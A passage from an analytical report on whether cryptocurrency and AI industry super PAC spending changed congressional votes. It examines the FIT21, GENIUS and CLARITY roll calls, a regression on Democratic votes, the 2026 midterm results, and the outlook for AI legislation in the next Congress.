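Republicans were already almost unanimous before most of the 2024 money arrived. Only three of the 211 who voted on FIT21 opposed it, and none opposed CLARITY in the House. Spending to help one Republican beat another could therefore change almost no votes on these bills. In early 2025 the industry's super PACs spent $1.67 million to help Randy Fine and more than half a million to help Jimmy Patronis, Republicans running in special elections in Florida. White describes the return as immediate, since both new members voted for GENIUS and CLARITY, but nearly any other Republican would have done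 the same.

Any effect on votes must therefore have come mainly from Democrats. Ferguson and colleagues argue that something changed among them in 2025, and describe the 78 Democratic votes for CLARITY as more than double the number expected. But the change looks small when CLARITY is compared with FIT21, a bill with a similar purpose that came to a vote fourteen months earlier. Of the Democrats who voted, 35% supported FIT21 (71 of 204) and 37% supported CLARITY (78 of 212), even though an election and about $130 million of industry spending came between the two votes.

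48% of House Democrats voted for GENIUS, a much larger share than voted for CLARITY. The House voted on both bills on the same day, so the amount of industry money each member had received was the same for both votes. The difference between the bills must therefore explain why at least 24 Democrats supported GENIUS but not CLARITY.

#### Switchers and newcomers

The party totals don't show how many individual Democrats changed their minds, because the House had an election between the two votes. The 78 Democrats who supported CLARITY include some who had opposed FIT21 and some who weren't in the House in 2024. At most 71 could have voted for both bills, so at least seven were switchers, newcomers or members who had missed the first vote. The real number is certainly higher, since some supporters of FIT21 had left Congress by 2025.

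Newcomers could account for the whole increase. If 30 of the 212 Democrats were new and supported CLARITY at the same 37% rate as everyone else, they would have cast 11 of the 78 votes. Returning members would have cast the other 67, compared with the 71 Democratic votes for FIT21, so their support would hardly have changed.

A returning member who switched might reflect conversion or threat, while a newcomer who replaced an opponent of FIT21 might reflect selection. Bowman's and Bush's seats are possible examples of selection. To check, an analyst would need to match the two roll calls name by name and compare the money that switchers and newcomers received.

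FIT21 is also an imperfect baseline because the House voted on it eleven weeks after Porter's defeat. If that defeat frightened some Democrats into supporting the bill, the 71 votes already include some effect of the spending, and the small rise afterwards understates the spending's total effect.

#### Eleven days in the Senate

The Senate's first vote on GENIUS shows that Democratic support could shift quickly without any new money. Five Democrats on the Banking Committee had helped approve the bill in March 2025. On 3 May, four of them joined five colleagues in a statement refusing to support the text as it stood. Gallego was among them, although Fairshake had just helped elect him. Every Democrat who voted on 8 May opposed opening debate. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, also opposed it, and the majority leader, John Thune, switched his vote to no only so that he could bring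 the bill back.

Eleven days later, 16 Democrats voted to go ahead. By then, negotiators had strengthened protections for customers if a stablecoin issuer failed and tightened the limits on large technology companies that wanted to issue stablecoins. Many Democrats had also wanted to bar the president's family from the business after a Trump family company launched its own stablecoin, but the negotiators had not done this.

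Fairshake had the same reserves and the same reputation on both dates, so neither can explain the reversal. The changes to the bill's text explain it better. The money may still have influenced what senators did between those dates, since those who feared or appreciated Fairshake had more reason to negotiate than to let the bill die. If so, part of its effect was on agenda control, and the final tally of 68 to 30 doesn't measure that part.

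### What the January 2026 regression found

Ferguson and colleagues give the most detailed estimate of the link between cryptocurrency money and votes. They studied how 212 House Democrats voted on GENIUS and CLARITY, and left out the Senate because it has too few members for this kind of analysis. Unlike most studies of money and votes, theirs includes independent expenditures.

To find the industry's money, they began with donors to cryptocurrency PACs and traced what else those donors gave. They then searched federal records for the names of companies, executives and billionaires tied to the industry, and corrected the results by hand. They found $765 million that went into US elections from 2021 to mid-2025. This is probably an underestimate, because they left out venture capitalists with only a loose connection to cryptocurrency.

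Each member's total includes gifts to committees the member controlled and independent expenditures supporting the member, minus those opposing the member. It covers the 2022 and 2024 elections and the 2026 cycle through July 2025. Only two weeks of that period came after the votes, so rewards for those votes can't have affected the results much.

In the model, each extra $1,000 was associated with a 0.2% rise in the odds of voting for GENIUS and a 0.1% rise for CLARITY, holding fixed the member's ideology, the share of the district's people who were Hispanic and the share of its households earning more than $200,000. If money had no connection to votes, chance would produce a link at least as strong as the GENIUS one less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008), and one at least as strong as the CLARITY one about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). The CLARITY result just misses the usual 5% cut-off, so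 it is weaker evidence of an effect, but it is not evidence of no effect.

Compounded over $100,000, these figures amount to a 22% increase in the odds for GENIUS and 11% for CLARITY. The Dodd-Frank study's 13.9% lies between them. But the published coefficients are rounded, so 0.002 could stand for anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025, or 16–28% per $100,000, even before accounting for chance.

The next table converts the estimates into probabilities for a member who would have a 50% chance of voting yes with no industry money.

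| Industry money received | Chance of voting for GENIUS | Chance of voting for CLARITY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| $10,000 | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| $100,000 | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| $300,000 | 64.6% | 57.4% |
| $1 million | 88.1% | 73.1% |

Most Democrats were near the top of this table. About 22% had received nothing, 55% less than $10,000 and 80% less than $100,000. For the 117 or so members below $10,000, the money could have changed the chance of a yes vote by at most about half a percentage point each, or about half a vote in total.

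Most of the estimated effect comes from the roughly 42 members who received more than $100,000. If they averaged $300,000 and each had a 50% chance of voting yes without the money, the estimate implies about six extra votes for GENIUS. The 52 members who received between $10,000 and $100,000 would add about one more. The total is about seven of the 102 Democratic votes for GENIUS, and the same calculation gives about four of the 78 for CLARITY. If the top group averaged $500,000 instead, the total for GENIUS would be about 11.

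The estimates of seven and four votes both fall within the earlier range of two to nine House votes for conversion on a contested bill. They are closer to upper limits than best guesses, because most members were probably much further from an even chance of voting yes than the calculation assumes. The model separated supporters from opponents quite well. Given one Democrat who voted yes and one who voted no, it gave the yes voter the higher probability of voting yes about 90% of the time.

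The model also doesn't rule out the possibility that Fairshake's money went to candidates who were already likely to support cryptocurrency. Fairshake says it chooses candidates for their views on the subject, with the help of Stand With Crypto's grades. Controlling for general ideology removes only part of this problem. Including each member's vote on FIT21 could have reduced it further.

None of this would have changed the outcome in the House. GENIUS had 92 more votes than it needed, and CLARITY would have passed 216 to 212 even if every Democrat had voted no.

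The estimate could also be too low, since it misses any effect on the party as a whole. Ferguson and colleagues report that the industry's donations to the Democratic National Committee and to party leaders, such as Chuck Schumer in the Senate and Hakeem Jeffries in the House, sometimes ran into the millions. If those donations made leaders less willing to press members to vote no, both funded and unfunded members would have been freer to vote yes.

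### Other reasons for the Democratic votes

Money received explains few of the 102 votes, and ideology had the strongest link to them. Ideology was measured with a standard score that uses members' votes to place them on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). A difference of 0.1 between two Democrats was associated with a rise from a 50% chance of supporting GENIUS to about 73%. In the same model, an equal rise would take almost $500,000 of industry money.

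The odds of a yes vote were also about 1.9 times as high in districts where the share of households earning over $200,000 was 10 percentage points larger, about the same difference as that associated with $320,000 of industry money. People with high incomes may own more cryptocurrency or work in finance or technology, and their representatives may simply have listened to them. Some of these districts are also home to many of the industry's donors, so the income and money figures partly measure the same thing.

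The link with Hispanic voters surprised the researchers. Members whose districts had a Hispanic share 10 points higher had about 32% higher odds of voting yes. The researchers suggest that members accepted the industry's argument that stablecoins make it cheaper for immigrants to send money to family abroad. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result.

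The threat of future spending is another possible reason. Porter and Brown had recently lost, and Fairshake entered 2025 with tens of millions of dollars in reserve. But Ferguson and colleagues found that neither a member's margin of victory nor the district's presidential vote made a difference.

That is only partial evidence against the threat explanation, because many House Democrats have more to fear from a primary than from a general election. Subtracting hostile spending can also weaken the measured link between money and votes, because a member who gives in after being attacked would appear in the data as a yes vote with a negative total. The data also exclude members whom the network helped to defeat, such as Bowman and Bush, who weren't in the House in 2025.

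The president's position probably explains little of the rise in Democratic support. President Biden's administration opposed FIT21, and most House Democrats followed its lead. Biden's departure removed that pressure, which should have raised support for CLARITY. But Trump's enthusiasm for the industry, and his family's profits from it, gave Democrats a new reason to oppose the bill. These two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

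The banks' position helps explain why GENIUS did better than CLARITY. Banks feared that interest on stablecoins would draw away their depositors, and GENIUS appeared to forbid issuers from paying it. According to Ferguson and colleagues, this was a major reason the main banking groups didn't fight the bill hard, though one large issuer was soon advertising returns of 10% through affiliated companies. A Democrat who voted for GENIUS therefore sided with one industry without angering another, and scholars expect money to have the most influence in that situation.

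### The Senate stops CLARITY

The Senate's vote on CLARITY in September 2026 was a stronger test of Fairshake's threat. The bill was the industry's main priority, and the election was seven weeks away. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that the industry had already spent $206 million on the election. Lobbyists had regularly warned senators that what happened to Brown in Ohio could happen to them.

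No Democrat voted to open debate, not even Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was seeking re-election in a closely divided state. The Democrats who did not vote for it also included Gallego and Slotkin, who had both voted for GENIUS the year before and for whom Fairshake had spent about $20 million. If that money had bought a lasting commitment from them, it should have shown in this vote.

The Senate vote to advance the Clarity Act failed 49 to 50, with four Republicans against (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). Early reports disagreed about the fourth. Two outlets named Rand Paul, but the Senate's record lists Susan Collins, along with Jerry Moran, Josh Hawley and Thom Tillis, according to The Stochastic Parrot, an automated site that checks news coverage (*The Fourth Republican 'No' Was Susan Collins*, 2026). Tillis supported the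 bill and switched to no only so that the Senate could vote on it again (The Contrarian, *CLARITY Act Fails in the Senate*, 2026). Counting him, the bill had at least 50 supporters and was about ten votes short.

The other three Republicans worried that CLARITY would reduce lending by community banks, Davis-Diver reports. Collins voted no during a close race in Maine, when an attack by Fairshake would have been most dangerous to her. Banks had mostly tolerated GENIUS, but they organised against CLARITY, and the crypto industry lost votes even among Republicans, who had been almost unanimous on GENIUS.

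Democrats objected to the bill's content and to the president's interest in it. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes a bill of more than 600 pages that would have given the CFTC most of the oversight, which critics saw as a way to avoid the stricter SEC. The Contrarian reports that public criticism focused on Trump's profits from cryptocurrency.

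By then the subject had become a prominent dispute between the parties, and the tobacco and gun votes suggest that money has the least effect in such disputes. Threats are also less effective when many members refuse together. Fairshake could spend $60 million against one senator, but it could not spend that much against each of 46.

Davis-Diver suggests that senators had realised most of the threats were empty. The vote fits that view, but the threat may also have been real and weaker than party loyalty and anger at Trump. The vote also doesn't rule out an effect earlier, when Democrats spent months negotiating over the bill rather than rejecting it outright.

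### The 2026 elections

The cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spent over $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had available, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Fairshake's three committees spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats, some of it in primaries.

They did best in primaries. White counts $48.5 million spent on competitive primaries and run-offs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. The winners included the Republican Senate candidates Andy Barr of Kentucky and Barry Moore of Alabama, and the Democratic House candidates Christian Menefee of Texas, Adrian Boafo of Maryland and Jasmine Clark of Georgia.

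The selection method can be used to estimate roughly how many votes these wins gained for the industry. Barr's and Moore's Republican rivals would probably also have voted with the industry, so those races changed few votes on cryptocurrency. Democrats are more divided. If the spending raised each of the three Democrats' chances of winning by 15 points, and each was 50 points more likely than the closest rival to vote with the industry, the expected gain would be about 0.2 House votes per bill (3 × 0.15 × 0.50).

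The industry's most expensive failure in the primaries was in Illinois, where it spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate, and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who won a House primary. In Florida, it spent $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert, who also won the primary. All three won their seats in November. A failed attack may leave a member less friendly to the industry than no attack would have, so an estimate of votes gained should subtract any votes lost this way.

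White considered at the time whether voters were reacting against technology money or Fairshake had simply chosen strong opponents. The results can't settle that, though Lang and Price (2026) report in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that some progressive Democrats campaigned against their rivals' ties to the industry.

The industry's largest loss came in Ohio. Brown's 2024 defeat there had done more than any other race to build Fairshake's reputation. When Brown ran in a special election for the state's other Senate seat, the industry spent about $64 million on the race, over 50% more than in 2024, and Brown won decisively. Trump was not on the ballot, the opponent was different, and Democrats did well across the country. These conditions evidently mattered more than the extra spending, which suggests that such conditions also mattered a great deal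 in 2024. Still, Brown might have won by more if the industry had spent nothing.

Fairshake's clearest success in November was in Nebraska, where it spent about $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging Senator Pete Ricketts. Ricketts, who had voted for CLARITY, kept the seat. In the House, the industry lost an ally when Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the subcommittee on digital assets, was defeated. It lost some control of the agenda as well as a vote, although Steil would have lost the chair anyway once Democrats won control of Congress.

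A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White, whose count differs slightly, separates the races by difficulty. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, about what would be expected by chance. It spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost. In its few competitive general elections, most of the money supported Republicans, who would have struggled that year anyway.

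Michigan's Senate races suggest that candidates may adjust to the money before they win a seat. The Republican Mike Rogers criticised Bitcoin in 2017 as a tool of criminals. By 2024 he was friendlier to the industry, but Fairshake spent more than $10 million supporting his opponent, Slotkin, and Rogers complained publicly about what a good grade from Stand With Crypto seemed to cost. In 2026 other cryptocurrency groups supported Rogers, who called himself a long-standing advocate and lost again. White suggests that Rogers may have changed position in the hope of attracting the industry's money. If so, the money influenced a candidate who had received none of it, much as a threat can influence someone without being carried out.

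White argues that much of the industry's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that the November results weakened that leverage. Lang and Price report that lobbyists were also asking whether the industry had backed the right candidates. Fairshake still had money, though, and told the new Congress that members would have to choose between protecting jobs and fighting progress. If fear of the network had been sustaining Democratic support, that support should now fall more among vulnerable members than among safe ones.

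CLARITY was still waiting for another Senate vote on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). The bill will expire with this Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass the same text. If it does, its supporters would have to start again in a Congress whose committees Democrats control.

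## What AI money did in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and their investors copied much of the cryptocurrency industry's approach to elections, but they disagree about what they want from Congress. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to the Tech Influence Watch figures that Stan reports. That is a little under half of what the cryptocurrency super PACs spent. Congress has held so few votes on AI since the spending began that nobody can yet test whether the money changed any of them.

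### The two camps

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, is another backer. By April 2026, the group said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported.

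The network shares backers and strategists with Fairshake and follows the same plan. Sledge describes that plan as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and supporting allies in both parties.

Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy, according to NPR (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Public First Action, which doesn't disclose its donors, says it has received donations from employees of rival AI companies.

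The two camps are closer on policy than their advertising battles suggest. Both support some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. They mainly disagree over federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, but even there they aren't complete opposites. A bill that combined a national standard with strict safety rules could therefore please or annoy both.

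Several smaller groups also spent money. Meta set up super PACs in 2025 for state elections, so they have little bearing on votes in Congress. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, supported Republican candidates for the Senate. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, campaigned for stronger AI rules. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' records on AI.

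### Where the $79 million went

The primary in New York's 12th district, fought over Alex Bores, drew about $27 million, a third of the total. The other 67 seats shared about $52 million, an average of roughly $770,000 each. Bores's race also changed which camp was spending more. In the spring, Transformer counted $8.15 million from "pro-innovation" groups and $3.56 million from "pro-safety" ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by late June the pro-safety groups were ahead by nearly $28 million to $22 million, and that about two-thirds of their money had gone to Bores.

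The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, although they had money for more. Leading the Future alone had $31 million available in July, according to Axios. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million, Stan reports.

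The observers Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. They may be right, but a group seeking access would also spend on safe seats. A network that plans to threaten members in 2027 also has a reason to save money, and $20 million is enough for several primaries.

Most of the industry's money went to Republicans. In a late-October count, Rouhandeh found that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. The Democratic figure may include the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores, in which case the groups' support for Democrats was much smaller.

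### The early primaries

The first tests of this spending came in March. In Texas's 10th district, American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won the nomination for a safe Republican seat. Transformer also lists wins for AI-backed candidates in Texas's 8th district and in North Carolina's 4th, where Public First supported the sitting member, Valerie Foushee. In Illinois two weeks later, the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent heavily and often lost, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Transformer lists a loss for an AI-backed candidate in the state's 2nd district and a win for another in the 8th.

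The AI-backed candidate won each of four Texas run-offs on 26 May, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker.

| Texas run-off | AI money behind the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9th district, Republican | $708,000 from Public First, including $98,000 against the rival | 69–31 |
| 35th district, Republican | $1.49 million from Public First | 58–42 |
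| 33rd district, Democratic | $400,000 from Public First | 55–45 |
| 19th district, Republican | $579,000 from Leading the Future | 66–34 |

Given these margins, the money probably did not decide most of the races. To change the winner in the 9th district, the advertising would have had to move 19% of voters from one candidate to the other. In the 33rd it would have had to move 5%, which is possible in a low-turnout run-off but would be a large effect for $400,000.

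The other candidates Leading the Future backed make its win rate even less informative. Fox News reported that it pledged $1.5 million for three Republicans in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. President Trump had already endorsed two of them, Aaron Flint and Chris McGowan. In a Republican primary, his endorsement probably helps more than a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising.

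White's *Election results* covers 88 seats where AI or cryptocurrency super PACs spent money before the general election. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of those primaries (91%), but only 72% of the $133.8 million they spent went to the winning side, because they lost some of their most expensive races, including the one in New York.

### New York's 12th district

Bores became a target of Leading the Future after sponsoring the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. On 23 June, he finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. There are good reasons to doubt that Leading the Future's $8 million decided the race. Forecasters had expected Lasher to win, and the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. More than twice as much AI money also went to supporting Bores as to opposing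 him.

In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. The race therefore probably changed little about how the district's representative will vote on AI, though Public First lost the chance to show that it could elect a champion of AI regulation.

Both networks may have cared more about how other politicians saw the race. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal. Leading the Future wanted politicians to believe they would face attacks if they pushed for AI rules without consulting the industry, and Public First wanted them to believe they could count on its support.

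That month's races, however, gave legislators deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill mixed evidence about the political risk. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that the spending had raised Bores's profile, and Bores said the race had moved AI to the forefront of politics. Leading the Future didn't publicly celebrate his defeat, and one of its critics took that as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the loss, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Axios also reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had campaigned against AI super PACs and rich technology donors, won a state Senate race after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

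### South Carolina and the general election

Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election supported Darline Graham, the Republican who had taken over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. Two of the network's super PACs spent $4.8 million, according to Stan, though other trackers give slightly lower totals. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

Graham's support for data centres became a main theme of the campaign. She said in an August debate that the country needed to build them, and Andrews nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website about it. Government That Works PAC, which supports Democrats, claimed in an advertisement that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". The industry's money gave her opponents something to attack, so it may have won her fewer votes than the advertising alone would suggest, or even lost her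 votes overall. A New York Times/Siena poll on 28 October had the candidates tied at 48%.

Republicans lost in many places in 2026, so Graham's loss doesn't show that voters punished him for the AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and *Accidental winners from the midterm elections* (Quarshie, 2026) reports that they won House districts Trump had carried by double digits in 2024. The next table shows seven contests with AI money. The amounts for South Carolina come from Stan, and the others come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

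| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
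| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Josh Turek (Democrat) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican), from AI groups | Adam Hamilton (Democrat) |
| North Carolina's 1st district | $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (Republican), from Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Colorado's 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |

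Democrats won all seven races, whether the AI money supported or opposed the Republican. The party's good year explains these wins, and most of the sums were too small to matter much in a Senate race.

The Colorado race is the most likely case of AI money helping a seat change hands. Rutinel had sponsored a state AI law that *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) calls the country's first comprehensive one, so Rutinel and Evans may well vote differently on AI regulation. Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, also spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in the primary. But the political mood that year favored opponents of Republicans in competitive districts, so the money may only have widened the margin.

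Both camps described their own results favourably. Leading the Future promoted its wins in the spring primaries. According to the article on the Lieu office's website, its candidates had won 25 of 28 primaries by then, and Public First had lost only Bores's race out of 11. After November, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is generous to Public First, because in a Fortune tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most of the Republicans that either camp supported lost. Public First had spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he then lost to a Democrat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

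### What the advertisements talked about

The two networks spent more than $50 million through their super PACs in nearly 50 races, but their television and digital advertisements largely left out AI, Curi reports. The advertisement for Gober in Texas mentioned technology only as investment that would help "defeat China", according to the Texas Tribune.

Smaller groups campaigned directly on AI. Guardrails Alliance attacked Republicans and Democrats over AI in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. In Michigan it supported El-Sayed, who called AI the most important issue of the election. Tomorrow Together ran similar advertisements against Republicans in four states. Alliance for a Better Future instead paid for an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

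Polls suggest that the larger networks chose other subjects because AI was unpopular. More than 75% of people in a September CNN poll had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their area. In March, 57% of voters in an NBC News poll said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. On the day of the congressional elections, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

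The local votes probably overstate national opposition, because places where residents are angry are more likely to hold a vote. They were also about construction, electricity and water rather than the safety of AI models. People who dislike AI don't necessarily choose candidates based on it. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen the most in importance but still ranked 29th.

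Money seems to have the most influence on bills that few voters follow, which could still include a technical bill on how companies test AI models. Many voters now follow bills on data centres, so members of both parties have good reason to be seen voting against the industry on them.

### Votes and laws before the money

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year pause on state AI laws. This was more than a month before Leading the Future launched, so neither network could have influenced the vote.

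In November 2025, Republican leaders tried again to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were promoting new language, which would probably be added to the annual defence bill. Congress has to pass that bill every year, so it is a good place to add a measure that would struggle alone. Negotiators left the language out, so no member had to take a recorded position on it. By this time Leading the Future had a large fund but had not yet influenced a congressional election. The threat of its spending could already have been affecting members, but evidently not enough to get the language into the bill.

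On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order gave the industry much of what it wanted without a vote in Congress.

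### Votes and laws since the money arrived

State governments kept passing AI laws while the networks were spending. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the executive order. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed a bill on transparency for the largest AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. These cases suggest that the industry's threats didn't deter everyone. They don't show what would have happened without the money, which may have weakened some bills and kept others from being introduced.

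Most of the activity in Congress was drafting. In March, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also contained rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent checks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

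Ten days before the draft bill came out, the anonymous tracker recorded $260,000 from American Mission supporting Obernolte. This looks like support for a legislator who already agreed with the group, not the reason he wrote the bill. He had already been working on a national AI framework, a long bipartisan bill takes months to write, and the spending became public only at the end. Supporting the bill's author could still matter later, when the text changes.

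The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that only the largest models reach. The bill would bar states from placing new duties on those developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the federal government could also restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Six members sponsored the bill a month after Bores's defeat, so the defeat had not scared everyone away from AI safety legislation, though the limit on state laws may have made this bill safer to sponsor.

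The bill then moved slowly. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in late August one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was still pushing for a committee vote in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee that month. None of the eleven AI bills that Saxena counted as clearing committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

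The House did pass one related bill, on 16 September. It would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need. It appears to be the Ratepayer Protection Act, which a committee approved 52 to 0 in July (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026). We can't use votes on a bill with that much support to distinguish members who received AI money from those who didn't. The bill also concerns electricity bills, which neither network had made its main cause.

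On 19 November, two weeks after voters gave Democrats control of the next Congress, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor" preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. This is close to the opposite of what Leading the Future wants. The timing suggests that the change of majority mattered more than the $20 million the network still had in the bank. Trahan had not published the full wording by the end of November, and the outline could change again.

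### How little there is to test

Broadband Breakfast's history of the fight over state laws, published on 29 November 2026, lists no congressional vote on the subject after July 2025. Another vote is most likely to come on the defence bill for 2027. By mid-October, the House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December, Congress was still considering whether to add stricter controls on exports of AI chips, The Washington Sun reported. A member's vote on the final bill would reveal little about their position on AI, because the bill covers the whole military.

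The Senate's AI vote described here was nearly unanimous and took place before the networks began spending. The House vote was on a bill that had passed its committee without opposition. These votes therefore include no roll call on AI regulation in which similar members voted differently after the spending began. For cryptocurrency, researchers had seven votes to compare, several of which split the Democrats.

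Committee votes could provide a little evidence, since eleven bills passed committee, but a committee has only a few dozen members and few of them received much AI money. An analyst could also use sponsor lists to check whether members facing a difficult primary became less willing to sponsor AI safety bills after Bores lost.

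## Forecasting AI votes in the Congress that opens in January 2027

Democrats will hold such large majorities in the next Congress that AI money is unlikely to decide many votes. By 4 December 2026 they had won 260 House seats, at least 87 more than the Republicans, with two races still uncalled. No party has won a House majority this large since the 1990 elections (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Democrats will also have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting the two independents who sit with them.

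### How many votes a bill needs

The AI networks disagree most about whether Congress should override state AI laws. A bill with ceiling preemption, which would stop states from enforcing stricter rules, is close to what Leading the Future wants. A bill that sets federal safety rules and lets stricter state laws stand is closer to what Public First wants. The table shows the votes each bill would need to pass if every member voted and the bill's main party stayed united.

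| Step | Safety bill that keeps stricter state laws | Bill with ceiling preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the House (218 votes) | Democrats can lose 42 of their own members | All 173 Republicans and 45 Democrats |
| Ending debate in the Senate (60 votes) | All 56 Democrats and 4 Republicans | All 44 Republicans and 16 Democrats |
| President Trump | Probably a veto, which 30 House and 11 Senate Republicans could help override | Probably a signature |

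Stevenson (2026) wrote in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that a veto override would need 31 House Republicans, based on an estimate of 259 Democratic seats. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stevenson that such coalitions no longer looked inconceivable.

Small groups of members have a lot of influence when a majority is narrow, as Michele Swers of Georgetown University told Lee. But Democrats will have a majority of 87, so an industry that wins over ten of them can't stop a bill the rest of the party supports. Democratic leaders will also decide which bills reach the floor. A petition to force a vote on ceiling preemption against their wishes would need at least 43 Democratic signatures, even if Republicans win both uncalled races.

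Democrats disagree about AI. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) reports that progressives such as Senator Bernie Sanders want to curb the development of "super intelligence" and pause the building of data centres. Representative Scott Peters of California, a moderate, called the discussion so far "pretty devoid of fact". An industry seeking the votes of 45 House Democrats would start with moderates like Peters. In the Senate, it would need 16 Democrats, the same number who voted to open debate on the GENIUS Act in May 2025.

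### Adding up the votes

The estimates for the separate routes combine into one sum:

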